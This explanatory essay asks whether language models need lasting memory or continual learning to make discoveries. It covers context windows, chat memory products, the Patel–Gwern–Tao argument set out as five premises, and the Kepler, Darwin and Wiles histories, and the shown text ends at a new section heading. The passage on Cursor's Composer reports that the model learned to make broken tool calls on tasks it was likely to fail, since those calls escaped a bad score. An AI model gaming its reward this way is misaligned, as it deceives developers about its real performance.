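# Do language models need lasting memory and years of incubation to make discoveries?

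## What a language model keeps and loses between sessions

A language model is a computer program that continues text piece by piece, which lets it answer questions, hold a conversation, write software or work through a proof. The best-known models are the ones behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Unless someone arranges otherwise, a model starts every new piece of work in the same state, with no trace of what it did before. People who make discoveries rarely work like that. Many spend years on one problem, and what they learned in the first year shapes what they try in the fifth. In 2025 and early 2026, several writers offered this difference as a reason why language models had discovered so little. Mathematical results reached with AI later in 2026 include proofs of the Riemann hypothesis (a statement about the distribution of prime numbers, open since 1859) and a solution of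 the Navier–Stokes problem (on the equations of fluid flow). Whether the writers' argument still holds after those results depends on exactly what a model loses when it stops work.

### Weights, context and sessions

A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit of a network influences the next. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a large model from late 2025, has an estimated trillion weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, a primer from the AI news site Transformer, gives the standard account, in which the weights begin as random numbers and training adjusts them little by little until the network responds usefully. For most of training, the task is to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The network reads a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token. The training procedure then shifts each weight slightly in the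 direction that would have made the real next token more probable. Later stages adjust the weights again, using people's ratings of answers or tasks that a program can score.

After the developer releases the model, its weights normally stay fixed. Praise or correction in a chat does not change them. Anthropic tells developers that it never changes the weights behind an existing model name and that it releases changed versions under new names.

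The text in front of the model does change during use. The context window is all the text a model can read at one time, including its own output so far. To produce each token, the computer runs the text in the window through the fixed weights, then appends the new token to the text. It stores some intermediate results to save computation, but it could recompute all of them from the text. So a model at five o'clock differs from the same model at noon only in the text added since then.

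Context windows have become large. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* gives a figure of one million tokens for the company's current models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 for the model of that name. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, 200,000 tokens is about 500 pages, so a million would fill about 2,500. Anthropic compares the window to working memory and warns that accuracy and recall decline as it fills.

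Text in the context window can change a model's behaviour a great deal. If a mathematician pastes in a definition invented that morning, the model may apply it correctly a minute later. This is called in-context learning. The text changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights, and the effect lasts only while the text stays in the window. According to Transformer, OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated in-context learning in 2020.

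A session is one complete run of a model, starting from an empty or prepared context. It may be a chat with a person or the run of an agent, which is a model that uses tools in a loop. The model outputs a call for a calculation or a web search, a surrounding program runs it and adds the result to the context, and the model continues. A long run can overflow the context window. Anthropic's main remedy is to replace the earlier parts of the conversation with a summary, so an agent can lose detail well before its session ends.

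Much of a current model's work never appears in its answer. Before replying, the model generates reasoning tokens as it tries approaches and checks them. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* says there are usually between a few hundred and tens of thousands of these tokens. They take up room in the context window as other text does, but OpenAI does not show users the raw version. Up to GPT-5.5, OpenAI's systems by default dropped the reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation and kept only the questions and answers. Starting with GPT-5.6, earlier reasoning stays available by default, according to OpenAI's *Model guidance*. Recent Claude models also keep theirs. But the reasoning does not carry over to other conversations. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check, on some Claude models, that ties each block of reasoning to the messages before it, so a developer cannot simply move the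 block into a different conversation.

### An afternoon on a lemma

Suppose a mathematician gives a model a lemma, a smaller statement needed for a larger proof. The lemma is about graphs, which are sets of points with edges joining some of the pairs. It states that any graph with *n* points that avoids a certain pattern of edges has at most *C*·*n*^(3/2) edges, for some constant *C*.

The model works from noon until five, when the session closes. It first tries induction, removing the point with the fewest edges and applying the lemma to what is left. This fails because each extra point raises the bound by only about 1.5·*C*·√*n*, while the removed point may have about 2·*C*·√*n* edges. The model then spends two hours on an argument that samples points at random, but the resulting bound is too large by a factor of log *n*. Late in the afternoon, it finds a useful reduction. Every graph contains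 a bipartite graph (one whose points split into two groups, with edges only between the groups) that keeps at least half of the edges. Deleting edges cannot create the forbidden pattern, so it is enough to prove the lemma for bipartite graphs and double the constant.

If nobody saves anything, the next session starts as the first did at noon, with the same weights and an empty context window. Models usually pick tokens partly at random, so the second attempt will not match the first word for word, but the same weights make the same ideas likely, and induction will probably come up early again. A fresh session may well find the reduction within minutes, since it is a textbook device, but the flaw in the sampling argument took two hours to find and could take two hours again.

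"Nothing saved" means that the next session receives nothing from the earlier one, even though a record may still exist on a disk. OpenAI stores API responses for 30 days by default, and users can often continue an old chat. But a stored conversation affects a new session only if a person or a program puts it into the context window. The visible part of the conversation may also lack the most useful details. For example, an answer that presents the reduction may leave out two attempts that failed in the hidden reasoning.

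Suppose instead that the model writes a page of notes before the session closes. In the next session, it reads the page and uses in-context learning to resume work at the bipartite case. Only what is on the page carries over. A note that sampling does not work, with no further detail, would steer the model away from the whole approach, whereas a note on where the factor of log *n* enters would let it look for a repair. The weights have not changed, so without the page the model would be back where it was at the start of the first session.

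Someone could also train the model on the afternoon's transcript, which would change its starting point even in a session with an empty window. The effect is hard to predict. The updated model might be able to state the three findings, or it might think of bipartite graphs more quickly in other problems, or neither. It might also get worse at something unrelated. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a November 2026 paper, claims that models can make such changes themselves, but this remains research. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay by a researcher in the field, says that a model can often learn a new task well in context, but that no universal recipe exists for carrying that knowledge beyond the context.

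### What current products save

Commercial chatbots now carry a good deal from one chat to the next, mostly by storing text rather than by changing the model's weights. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's memory developed. In April 2024 ChatGPT gained a list of saved memories, short notes that it wrote during a chat, typically when the user asked. A year later OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which compiles memories from past chats. The 2026 version also revises stored memories, so a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore becomes a note about a past one. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the system does not retain every detail from every conversation.

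During a chat, Claude saves its memory as short files, one for each topic. On paid plans it can also search old conversations on request and bring what it finds into the current one, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* points out that users can read, correct or delete each file. Nobody can do this as neatly with a fact spread across a model's weights.

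Both companies designed these features mainly to remember the user's preferences, circumstances and projects. After the afternoon on the lemma, such a system would plausibly record that the user studies graphs with a forbidden pattern and has reached the bipartite case. It might drop details such as the exact step where the logarithm appeared.

The clearest exception to fixed weights among widely used products is Tab, the model that suggests edits as programmers type in Cursor's code editor. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor trained the model on users' reactions to its suggestions, taking 1.5 to 2 hours to release each version and collect the data for the next. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

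*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the same approach for Composer, Cursor's model for larger coding tasks. Each cycle gathers billions of tokens from users' interactions, converts users' reactions into reward scores, adjusts all the model's weights and tests the result before release. A cycle takes about five hours. In a live comparison, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

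These changes to the weights do come from use, but they pool the reactions of many people, and the model learns whatever the reward measures. At one stage the training data left out invalid tool calls, and Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those calls never received a bad score. A programmer who spends an afternoon with Composer on one difficult bug has no reason to expect the next day's version to retain the findings.

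### Information, skill and unprompted thought

People who say that language models have no memory may mean several different things, and the remedies differ. One is keeping information, which means that a later session has access to a finding, such as the fact that sampling loses a factor of log *n*. A text file is enough for this if someone writes the finding down and the next session reads it.

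Gaining a skill or a concept means getting better at problems that the file does not mention. After the same afternoon, a student might start noticing early when a sampling argument is about to lose a logarithm, even in problems unrelated to graphs, and might struggle to explain how they can tell. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* gives the example of a mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts, learns the next one faster, and may understand the older ones better as a result. According to the essay, current language models are weakest at this kind of cumulative learning, but a model might learn a new domain less efficiently than a mathematician and still reach new insights in it.

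Language models also don't think between sessions, because their weights are a file and no computation runs until a request arrives. A mathematician, by contrast, may find the missing step of a proof on the walk home. A programmer can narrow this gap fairly easily by scheduling a nightly request with the notes attached. ChatGPT's dreaming already runs in the background, but as OpenAI describes it, the process updates stored memories for later chats and does not resume work on unsolved problems.

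In existing products, improving a model's skills and remembering a user's affairs are largely separate. Cursor's updates make its models slightly more skilful but preserve almost nothing about any one user's problem. Claude's topic files store information about the user's affairs without changing how skilful the model is.

### From one model to the next

A released model's weights are fixed, but companies keep releasing new models, and each can learn from more recent text. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives a cutoff of August 2023 for Claude Opus 3 and January 2026 for Claude Fable 5. OpenAI gives April 30, 2026 for GPT-6 Astra. If the mathematician publishes the lemma, a later model may learn it in training, along with other people's papers that use it. So some learning happens across successive models, but only after publication and another round of training.

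OpenAI may also use chats from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves that setting on, but it excludes business accounts by default. Papers seldom report failed attempts, so a record of the two hours spent on sampling would have to reach a later model through these chats, a less certain route, if it reached one at all.

Publishing a result has traditionally meant that another person follows the argument before the field relies on it. Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, can change that order. An author, human or machine, writes both the statement and the proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel rejects the proof unless every step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms and earlier results. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended claim, but the statement is usually far shorter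 than the proof, which they do not have to follow. Mathematicians can therefore accept a result as soon as it passes and work out later why it is true.

Lean files can also carry work from session to session. The afternoon's reduction could go into one as a checked theorem: if the bound holds for bipartite graphs with constant *C*, it holds for all graphs with constant 2*C*. The keyword "sorry" can serve as a placeholder for the missing bipartite proof. Any later session can build on that theorem without repeating the work or taking it on trust. Dead ends are harder to record this way because a failed attempt is rarely a theorem. A file of checked statements has no natural place for the reason someone gave up on induction, or for a hunch about what to try next.

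## The argument that discovery needs accumulated understanding

Several writers have pointed to this forgetting to try to answer a question that the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked in August 2023. In *The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, he asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, why models that had memorised almost everything people have written had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel said that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice two things causing the same symptom, and would see a cure in it.

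Amodei agreed that there had been no big discoveries. He thought models already had enough knowledge, especially in biology, to make such connections but lacked the skill to put the facts together, and he expected larger models to have that skill. Earlier in the conversation, he had mentioned that chatbots lack a long life of experience, but only to explain why they were hard to compare with employees.

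The economist Alex Tabarrok repeated the question in February 2025 in *Dwarkesh's Question*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. In 2023 he had quipped that models had probably made such connections but nobody had asked for them. He was now less sure, and he relayed Patel's report that nobody had given a good answer.

That was a fair description of early 2025, but in mathematics it stopped being true in 2026. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found a counterexample to the unit-distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points can lie exactly one unit apart (Quanta Magazine, *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*). On 8 September, OpenAI announced its solution to Navier–Stokes, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, perhaps the best-known list of open questions in mathematics (De Toffoli and Duede 2026, *After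 Math*). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed on 20 November. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates 2026) credits it to the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude.

The unit-distance counterexample looked to Patel like the kind of connection he had asked Amodei about, so he changed his question. In June 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AI and the future of math*, he told Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, that he was "totally moving the goalpost". He proposed two harder tests: posing interesting problems, and inventing concepts that unify or create fields.

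### Patel, Gwern and Tao

Patel gave his own account of what models lack in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) He imagines a saxophone teacher who sends each pupil away at her first mistake and writes detailed instructions about what went wrong. The next pupil reads the instructions and tries to play Charlie Parker without ever having practised. Patel argues that no pupil will learn to play from the instructions, however well the teacher refines them. Each new session of a model is like a new pupil, because instructions are all that a user can pass on.

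Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and he rated the results five out of ten. When he rewrote a model's bad paragraphs and showed it his versions, its next suggestions improved, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. When he used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it would often undo a hard-won optimisation after summarising a long conversation, because the summary left out the reason for it.

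The saxophone and the lost optimisation are different kinds of failure, because a better summary would have saved the optimisation, but nobody can write down everything a player's lips and fingers learn. Patel himself expected summaries to be less brittle in software engineering, where most of the work is text, and the same may be true of mathematics. Sanderson told him how Lagrange came to study polynomial equations through their symmetries. About fifty years later Abel and Galois read Lagrange and took the idea much further, so in that case writing did pass on his understanding. But Abel and Galois also had years of practice, which the saxophone pupils never get.

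The June essay is about ordinary jobs. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel extended the point to research, calling it "super implausible" that an automated researcher could discover the algorithm for AGI without the basic learning abilities of a child. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. His view of jobs has changed less. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, from the same month, he says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot be his video editor. He still thinks models learn poorly, but he no longer infers that they cannot do original research.

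Gwern's 2025 essay *LLM Daydreaming* ties memory to discovery more directly. It starts from Patel's question and names two faculties that models lack. The first is continual learning. Gwern argues that a model with fixed weights cannot get far beyond what it already knows, and that ideas so close to existing knowledge cannot be very new. Gwern compares such models to people with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new lasting memories, and knows of none who produced a major novelty. The second is continual thinking. People keep processing their thoughts while they rest or sleep, and may have an idea about something they had long stopped considering. Gwern proposes a "daydreaming loop", a background process in which a model keeps combining stored ideas and saves the good results.

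The comparison with amnesia is suggestive but weak evidence. Few people have amnesia and major discoveries are rare, so we would expect hardly any major discoveries by people with amnesia even if it did no harm to creativity. Someone with severe amnesia may also lose track of an argument within minutes, whereas a model can have hundreds of pages of its own work in its context. And a proof can reach an unexpected result through a long series of steps that are each close to what is already known.

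Terence Tao, a mathematician and Fields medallist, described how this looks in practice in Patel's March 2026 interview *Kepler, Newton, and the true nature of mathematical discovery*. By then, people using AI had solved about fifty of the roughly 1,100 problems in a collection of Erdős's questions. Tao compared the unsolved ones to cliffs of unknown height in a dark mountain range, and AI tools to machines that can jump two metres, higher than any human. He said the machines had reached the tops of the lowest cliffs, but could not jump a little way up, hold on, pull others up and jump again from there.

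Tao contrasted this with working alongside a colleague. One of them has an idea, they test it, and when it fails they change it. Over time they map out what works. He thought models could imitate this only a little. Patel asked whether a model's understanding advances when it works on a problem. Tao said no, because the model starts a new session with no memory of the work and no new skills for related problems. Some of the work might eventually reach the next generation of models through their training data.

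Tao said that models forget, and also that they had been very bad at making partial progress or finding intermediate goals. Better memory would solve only the first problem, because a model that makes no partial progress during a session has little worth saving afterward. He was describing the models of early 2026, and said cumulative progress was "still not quite there yet".

### The argument in five premises

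None of the three sets out a complete argument. Combined and made explicit, their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Breakthroughs rest on years of retained progress. People who make them start from partial results and understanding that they gained in earlier attempts.
2. Time away from a problem adds something that continuous work does not.
3. A model by itself retains nothing from one session to the next.
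4. Text in the context window cannot replace learning in the weights.
5. Longer reasoning or more attempts cannot make up the difference.

Therefore, language models will rarely make breakthroughs.

Premise 3 is true of any model that starts each session with the same weights and an empty context. But developers can easily give a model notes, let it reason for longer or run it many times, so the argument needs premises 4 and 5 to rule out these remedies. If either good notes or many attempts are enough, the conclusion fails even if the other premises are true. The argument works without premise 2, but time away from a problem could give people an advantage even over a model with perfect notes.

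The argument also assumes that nobody trains the model on its own work between sessions, but Gwern points out that models don't have to stay frozen. It further assumes that no human partner remembers the work for the model. Alpöge could have done so during the work on the Riemann hypothesis, although McBurnett quotes him in *After the heroes* (2026) as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

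Whether discovery needs accumulated understanding depends largely on what counts as a breakthrough. Sanderson distinguishes between connecting two mountains of ideas and building a new one. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem connected elliptic curves with modular forms, and mathematicians had to develop both theories before anyone could ask the question that linked them. Years of retained progress seem more necessary for building a theory than for noticing a link between two existing ones. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. He originally asked only for a new connection that led to a discovery, and by that standard the argument's conclusion is already false in mathematics. Someone who now requires a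 new field is defending a narrower claim, and would also have to say that many famous human proofs were not breakthroughs.

Other writers defend individual premises. New Savanna's *Dwarkesh's problems with LLMs* (2025) gives an architectural reason for premise 4. An ordinary computer keeps memory apart from processing, so an engineer can add more memory. In a language model the two are mixed, and it is unclear where a new memory should go or how it should connect to old ones. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and Khurram Javed argue more broadly in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that the world is far too complex for any agent to capture once and for all, so an agent has to keep updating what it has learned. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, also argues that learning in the weights is essential.

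| | 1. Years of progress | 2. Time away | 3. Nothing retained | 4. Text cannot replace learning | 5. Effort cannot replace memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, June 2025, for the Dwarkesh Podcast | Not discussed | Not discussed | Accepts | Accepts, with less confidence for software | Not discussed |
| Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming* | Accepts that novelty needs learning, but not that it takes years | Accepts | Accepts | Not discussed directly | Doubts: costly background search might work |
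| Tao, speaking to Patel | Accepts | Hints at it | Accepts | Not discussed | Accepts for the hardest problems |
| New Savanna | Not discussed | Not discussed | Accepts | Accepts | Not discussed |

Tao's hint about time away comes from a year he spent at the Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre with few distractions. The first weeks were productive, but he finds that he runs out of inspiration after several months there. He doubted that fully autonomous, one-shot attempts were the right approach to the hardest problems, and expected more from people working with AI. He also mentioned low success rates in systematic trials.

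Other explanations for the lack of discoveries don't depend on any of the five premises. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Amodei attributed the lack to insufficient skill. If he was right, discoveries should have appeared as models improved, even with no change in memory. The results of 2026 fit that prediction but don't confirm it, because developers also improved notes, agents and long reasoning over the same period.

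### What each premise predicts

If breakthroughs require years of retained progress, successful solutions should reuse pieces of the solver's earlier attempts, and newcomers should rarely beat people who have worked on a problem for years. Records of successful AI projects should show results from one session reappearing in later ones. If a model solved a famous problem in a single session, with nothing carried over from earlier ones, that would count against the premise. Patel says the Navier–Stokes solution took 88 hours. That is strong evidence against a need for years, at least for a machine, but the model could still have built up partial results during that time.

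It also had decades of other people's work to draw on. Tao remarked that hardly anyone now solves a problem without relying on earlier literature. If premise 1 counts progress by anyone, it is nearly impossible to refute, and models have access to most of that progress. The premise separates people from models only if it means the solver's own progress.

A natural way to test whether time away helps is to compare people who take a break with people who spend the same total time on the problem without one. If breaks help, the implications for models depend on the reason. The brain may keep working on the problem during the break, which a model cannot do while nothing is running. Or a wrong approach may fade from memory. In that case, forgetting would help, and a model would get the same benefit immediately from a fresh session.

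The simplest prediction follows from Premise 3. If a model attempts the same problem in a hundred separate sessions and saves nothing between them, the last session should be no more likely to succeed than the first. If the success rate rises once the model can read notes from earlier sessions, the notes caused the increase.

To test premise 4, a researcher could give one copy of a model full notes on a new theory, train another copy on the same material, and give both problems that require the theory. If the premise is right, the trained copy should do better, and the gap should be wider for theories less like anything in the original training data. A breakthrough by a system that carried over only text would count against the premise. The notes need to be good, or the experiment will show only that a summary can leave out something important, as Patel found with Claude Code.

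Some of Patel's readers expected the gap to be smaller than he did. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented on the June essay that people at work mostly learn by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could do something similar. He thinks models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but he sees these as differences of degree. In *Dwarkesh Patel on continual learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that memory features and small updates can teach a model a user's preferences, but not that they can change the model radically. A commenter on the December essay suggests that in-context learning and notes might eventually serve as continual learning.

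If premise 5 is true, longer reasoning and additional attempts should soon stop helping on hard problems, while a system that builds on its partial results should keep improving. The story of Kepler, which Tao told in the same interview, can support either side. Patel suggested that Kepler had worked much like a language model, trying relationships at random for twenty years, including musical harmonies and nested geometric solids, until one matched the data. If so, many attempts and a good check might make much of the accumulated understanding unnecessary. Tao stressed the importance of the check, since Kepler's data came from Tycho Brahe, whose observations were ten times more precise than any before them. But Tao also said that Kepler spent years working out how to extract the planets' orbits from those data, and that his third law came ten years after the first two. Kepler could use what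 he learned from earlier attempts in later ones, so they were not independent guesses.

The argument also has trouble explaining differences between fields. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) finds faster progress in some fields but not in others. Progress in mathematical optimisation has not sped up noticeably, which is puzzling because researchers reported in January that a simple model had improved the best known results on all five problems they tried. Models forget in every field, so forgetting alone cannot explain these differences. Some fields may depend more on retained progress, or the differences may come from other factors, such as how much computing researchers buy or how easily they can check an answer.

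### Impossible, or slower and costlier

People who use this argument may be making either of two claims. The strong claim is that a model that does not learn in its weights cannot make a breakthrough. New Savanna comes close to this when it says that continual learning will need new architectures built on a different physical substrate. One clear counterexample would refute the strong claim, and the unit-distance result is a good candidate.

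The weak claim is that a model that doesn't accumulate understanding can make breakthroughs, but needs more time or computing than a similar model that does. Gwern estimates that background thinking might cost up to about twenty times as much as ordinary use, and a good solution to a research task perhaps a hundred times as much. A breakthrough by a model without retained progress would not refute the weak claim, because testing it requires comparing how much time or computing equally capable systems use with and without retained progress.

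A small calculation based on Tao's handholds shows how much keeping partial progress could matter. Suppose a proof needs five steps in order, and each try at a step has a one-in-ten chance of success. A climber who keeps every completed step needs ten tries per step on average, or fifty in total. A climber who falls to the bottom after each failure has to get all five steps right in a row, which happens on average once in 100,000 climbs. In general, with *m* steps and a chance *q* of success at each, the first climber needs about *m*/*q* tries and the second about 1/*q*^*m* climbs. A company with enough computers might be able to run 100,000 climbs. With fifteen steps it would need 10^15, and the weak claim would be as discouraging in practice as the strong one.

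But a model falls to the bottom only when a session ends with nothing saved, not after each failed try. If fifty tries fit into one session, the model can keep its completed steps in context and loses nothing by forgetting them afterwards. The calculation also assumes that the climber knows which steps have succeeded. Lean can confirm that a lemma is true, but not that it helps prove the theorem, so a model that saves a true but useless lemma may spend its next session pursuing the wrong approach.

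## What people accumulate over years on one problem

A long struggle does not by itself show that the solver accumulated anything. Someone who has a 1% chance of solving a problem each month, and learns nothing from failing, will still take about eight years on average. A case supports the first premise, that breakthroughs rest on years of retained progress, only if the final solution used something from the earlier work. Johannes Kepler, Charles Darwin and Andrew Wiles all left enough written records for historians to check whether theirs did.

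### Kepler's wrong laws

In 1609 Kepler published his first two laws, that planets move in ellipses and that the line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. His third law, published in 1619, is that the square of a planet's period (the time it takes to orbit the sun) is proportional to the cube of its distance from the sun. Patel's description of Kepler trying relationships at random fits his first year of work quite well. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Johannes Kepler* (2008), he spent most of the summer of 1595 on schemes that failed before he thought of spacing the planets by nesting the five regular solids between their spheres.

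He also wanted a rule linking a planet's distance from the sun to its period, the time it takes to complete an orbit. He reasoned that a force from the sun moved the planets, so a more distant planet would take longer because the push was weaker and the path was longer. By his rule of 1596, a planet 10% farther out should take about 20% longer to complete an orbit, but the correct figure is about 15%. The rule put Jupiter's distance at 0.574 of Saturn's, very close to Copernicus's figure of 0.572, but it put Mercury's at 0.563 of Venus's, compared with Copernicus's 0.500.

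Both theories were wrong, but Kepler kept the idea of a force from the sun. *The Composition of Kepler's Astronomia nova* (Voelkel, 2001) traces this idea from a student disputation of 1593 to the laws of 1609. In 1600 Kepler joined the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who set him to work on Mars. Because he believed the sun moved the planets, Kepler measured Mars's orbit from the sun, while Copernicus and Brahe had used the centre of the earth's orbit. He also checked whether the earth speeds up when it is closer to the sun, and found that it does. Astronomers since antiquity had assumed it moved at a constant speed on an off-centre circle.

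Kepler needed several more years to find the shape of Mars's orbit. He tested a circle against twelve observations and found errors of up to eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the moon's width. According to the website Kepler's Discovery, Ptolemy had not claimed to be accurate to better than ten minutes, so an earlier astronomer might have accepted the circle. Kepler rejected it because he trusted Brahe's observations. The Victorian historian William Whewell lists the other hypotheses Kepler compared. When he applied his physical rule for the planet's speed, a circle and a narrow ellipse each missed by about eight minutes, in opposite directions, and he then tried a curve between the two. The two failures were useful because they left only a narrow band in which the answer could lie.

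The Linda Hall Library describes Kepler's *Astronomia nova* (1609) as a kind of diary with the wrong turns left in, but Voelkel calls the story rhetorical. According to Voelkel, Kepler used physics from the start. He knew that astronomers disliked physical arguments, so he arranged the book to suggest that he had turned to physics only after the best model of the traditional kind had failed. If Voelkel is right, Kepler searched less randomly than his book suggests.

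Kepler found his third law, which correctly relates a planet's distance to its period, 22 years after the wrong rule. Tao told Patel that Kepler was also lucky, because he had only six planets to fit. Johann Bode later fitted a curve to the planets' distances in much the same way. Uranus and Ceres matched the curve when astronomers discovered them, but Neptune was far off.

### Darwin's notebooks

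Darwin opened his first notebook on how species change in July 1837, nine months after he came home on the *Beagle*. On 28 September 1838 he read Thomas Malthus on how populations outgrow their food supply, and he realised that in the resulting struggle the better-adapted individuals would survive and breed. In his autobiography he describes this as the point when he finally had a theory to work with. The psychologist Howard Gruber studied the notebooks for *Darwin on Man* (1974) and found that the theory had developed much more gradually.

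Darwin's theory of 1837 involved monads, simple living particles that arise from lifeless matter and change with their surroundings. All the species descended from one monad were supposed to die out when its lifespan ended. He gave up monads within months, but he kept the branching tree of species that he had drawn while working out what monads implied. Before he read Malthus, he had also written about variation and the work of animal breeders, but had not yet connected the two. Gruber notes that Darwin did not mark the Malthus entry as a triumph, and that the next day he was writing about the sexual curiosity of primates.

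Darwin had the idea of natural selection in 1838 but took another 21 years to publish *On the Origin of Species*. He wrote a sketch in 1842 and a long essay in 1844, then spent eight years studying barnacles, which taught him how much the members of one species vary. These years of work probably did more to make the book convincing than to produce its central idea, since he already had it when they began, and Alfred Russel Wallace sent him much the same idea in 1858.

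### Wiles's abandoned approach

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. In the summer of 1986, Ken Ribet proved that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, which are certain cubic equations. The conjecture says that every such curve is modular, meaning that it corresponds to a function with an unusually large number of symmetries. Andrew Wiles started working on the conjecture almost at once. *Modular elliptic curves and Fermat's Last Theorem* (Wiles, 1995) gives the proof and a dated account of the next eight years.

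Wiles already had relevant skill from several years of work in Iwasawa theory, which studies infinite towers of number systems. In an earlier proof, he had replaced the tower with a carefully chosen infinite list of primes. Even so, according to NOVA's *The Proof* (1997), he spent the first two years looking for a strategy and finished the first step after three. Nobody had found a way to count the curves themselves, so in that step he turned them into Galois representations, which he could count.

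In the late 1980s Wiles restated the problem in terms of rings, systems whose elements can be added and multiplied. One ring described all the representations of the right kind, and another described those that come from modular forms. He had to show that the two were the same. For a long time the new version looked no easier than the old one. In the spring of 1991 he found that he could test whether the rings matched by comparing two numbers, which he calls the turning point of the whole proof. He got the idea for one of the numbers from a paper that had struck him some years earlier, and he had already noticed a use for the other.

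Wiles still had to bound the size of a certain group. His own method, which used extra primes, had stalled, and in August 1991 he dropped it for a construction by Matthias Flach that looked more promising. He announced a complete proof in June 1993, but that autumn he realised that the part based on Flach's work had a gap. Richard Taylor joined him in January 1994, but they could not repair it. On 19 September Wiles looked at the argument one last time, mainly to state exactly why it failed, and saw how to make his own method work, three years after he had abandoned it.

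Wiles had learned two of the pieces he needed since 1991. One was a result that Ehud de Shalit explained to him at the conference where Wiles announced the proof. It applied to a different type of prime from those in his old method. The other was the usefulness of a special set of primes of that type, which he noticed only while trying to extend Flach's work, so the failed route helped to rescue the earlier one. Wiles adds that he first switched to these primes "almost unconsciously" while giving a lecture, so he probably would not have recorded the switch as an important finding at the time.

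| Carried forward | Kepler | Darwin | Wiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed routes | Circle and narrow ellipse | Monads | His own method of 1991, then Flach's |
| Intermediate results | The earth's changing speed | Variation within species | The test with two numbers |
| New representation | The sun as the source of motion | The branching tree | Rings |
| Skill | Fitting orbits to observations | Classifying animals | Iwasawa theory |
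| Sense of what is promising | Orbits have physical causes | Small changes add up | Flach's method looked better, wrongly |

All three cases pass the test of reuse, and in each the successful theory depended on something from a failed one. This is good evidence that retained progress can matter, at least for problems like these. But the cases don't show that one person had to keep all of it in their head. Kepler and Darwin wrote most of theirs down, and much of what Wiles reused was mathematics that another specialist could have read. The skill and the sense of what is promising are harder to pass on, although that sense misled Wiles for three years.

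### Ten years of preparation

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master placed about sixteen pieces correctly, a good amateur about eight and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the beginner. Chase and Simon concluded that the master recognized familiar groups of pieces, or chunks, and remembered each as a single item. They thought a master might know tens of thousands of chunks, and observed that nobody seemed to become a grandmaster without about ten years of intense study. Fernand Gobet and Simon later found that strong players do have a small advantage with random positions, perhaps because even those contain a few familiar patterns by chance.

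John Hayes looked for a similar delay in music. He took about 500 works by 76 famous composers that were still being recorded often, and counted how many years into the composer's career each work came. Only three came before the tenth year, and those were from years eight and nine. For painters, the delay was closer to six years.

These figures have weaknesses. Hayes counted from when a composer began serious study, often in childhood, so part of the delay may just be the time it takes to grow up. He also had no comparison group of people who studied for ten years and wrote nothing memorable. Years of practice also explain only some of the differences between people. When Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald pooled 88 studies in 2014, deliberate practice accounted for 26% of the variation in performance at games, 21% in music and less than 1% in professions.

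The bigger problem for the first premise is that these are years spent in a field, not necessarily on one problem. In 2018 Lisa Piccirillo, then a graduate student, heard at a conference about a question on the Conway knot that had been open for about fifty years. She answered it within a week. She had years of training in closely related mathematics but had not spent years on the knot, whereas Wiles had spent years both in his field and on his problem.

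A language model also prepares extensively, since its training covers far more mathematics than any student reads. It is uncertain whether this gives the model the equivalent of a mathematician's chunks. The research on expertise supports the claim that extensive learning is needed at some point, which is weaker than the first premise. It gives no reason to think that the learning must continue after work on a particular problem begins.

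### Progress shared between people

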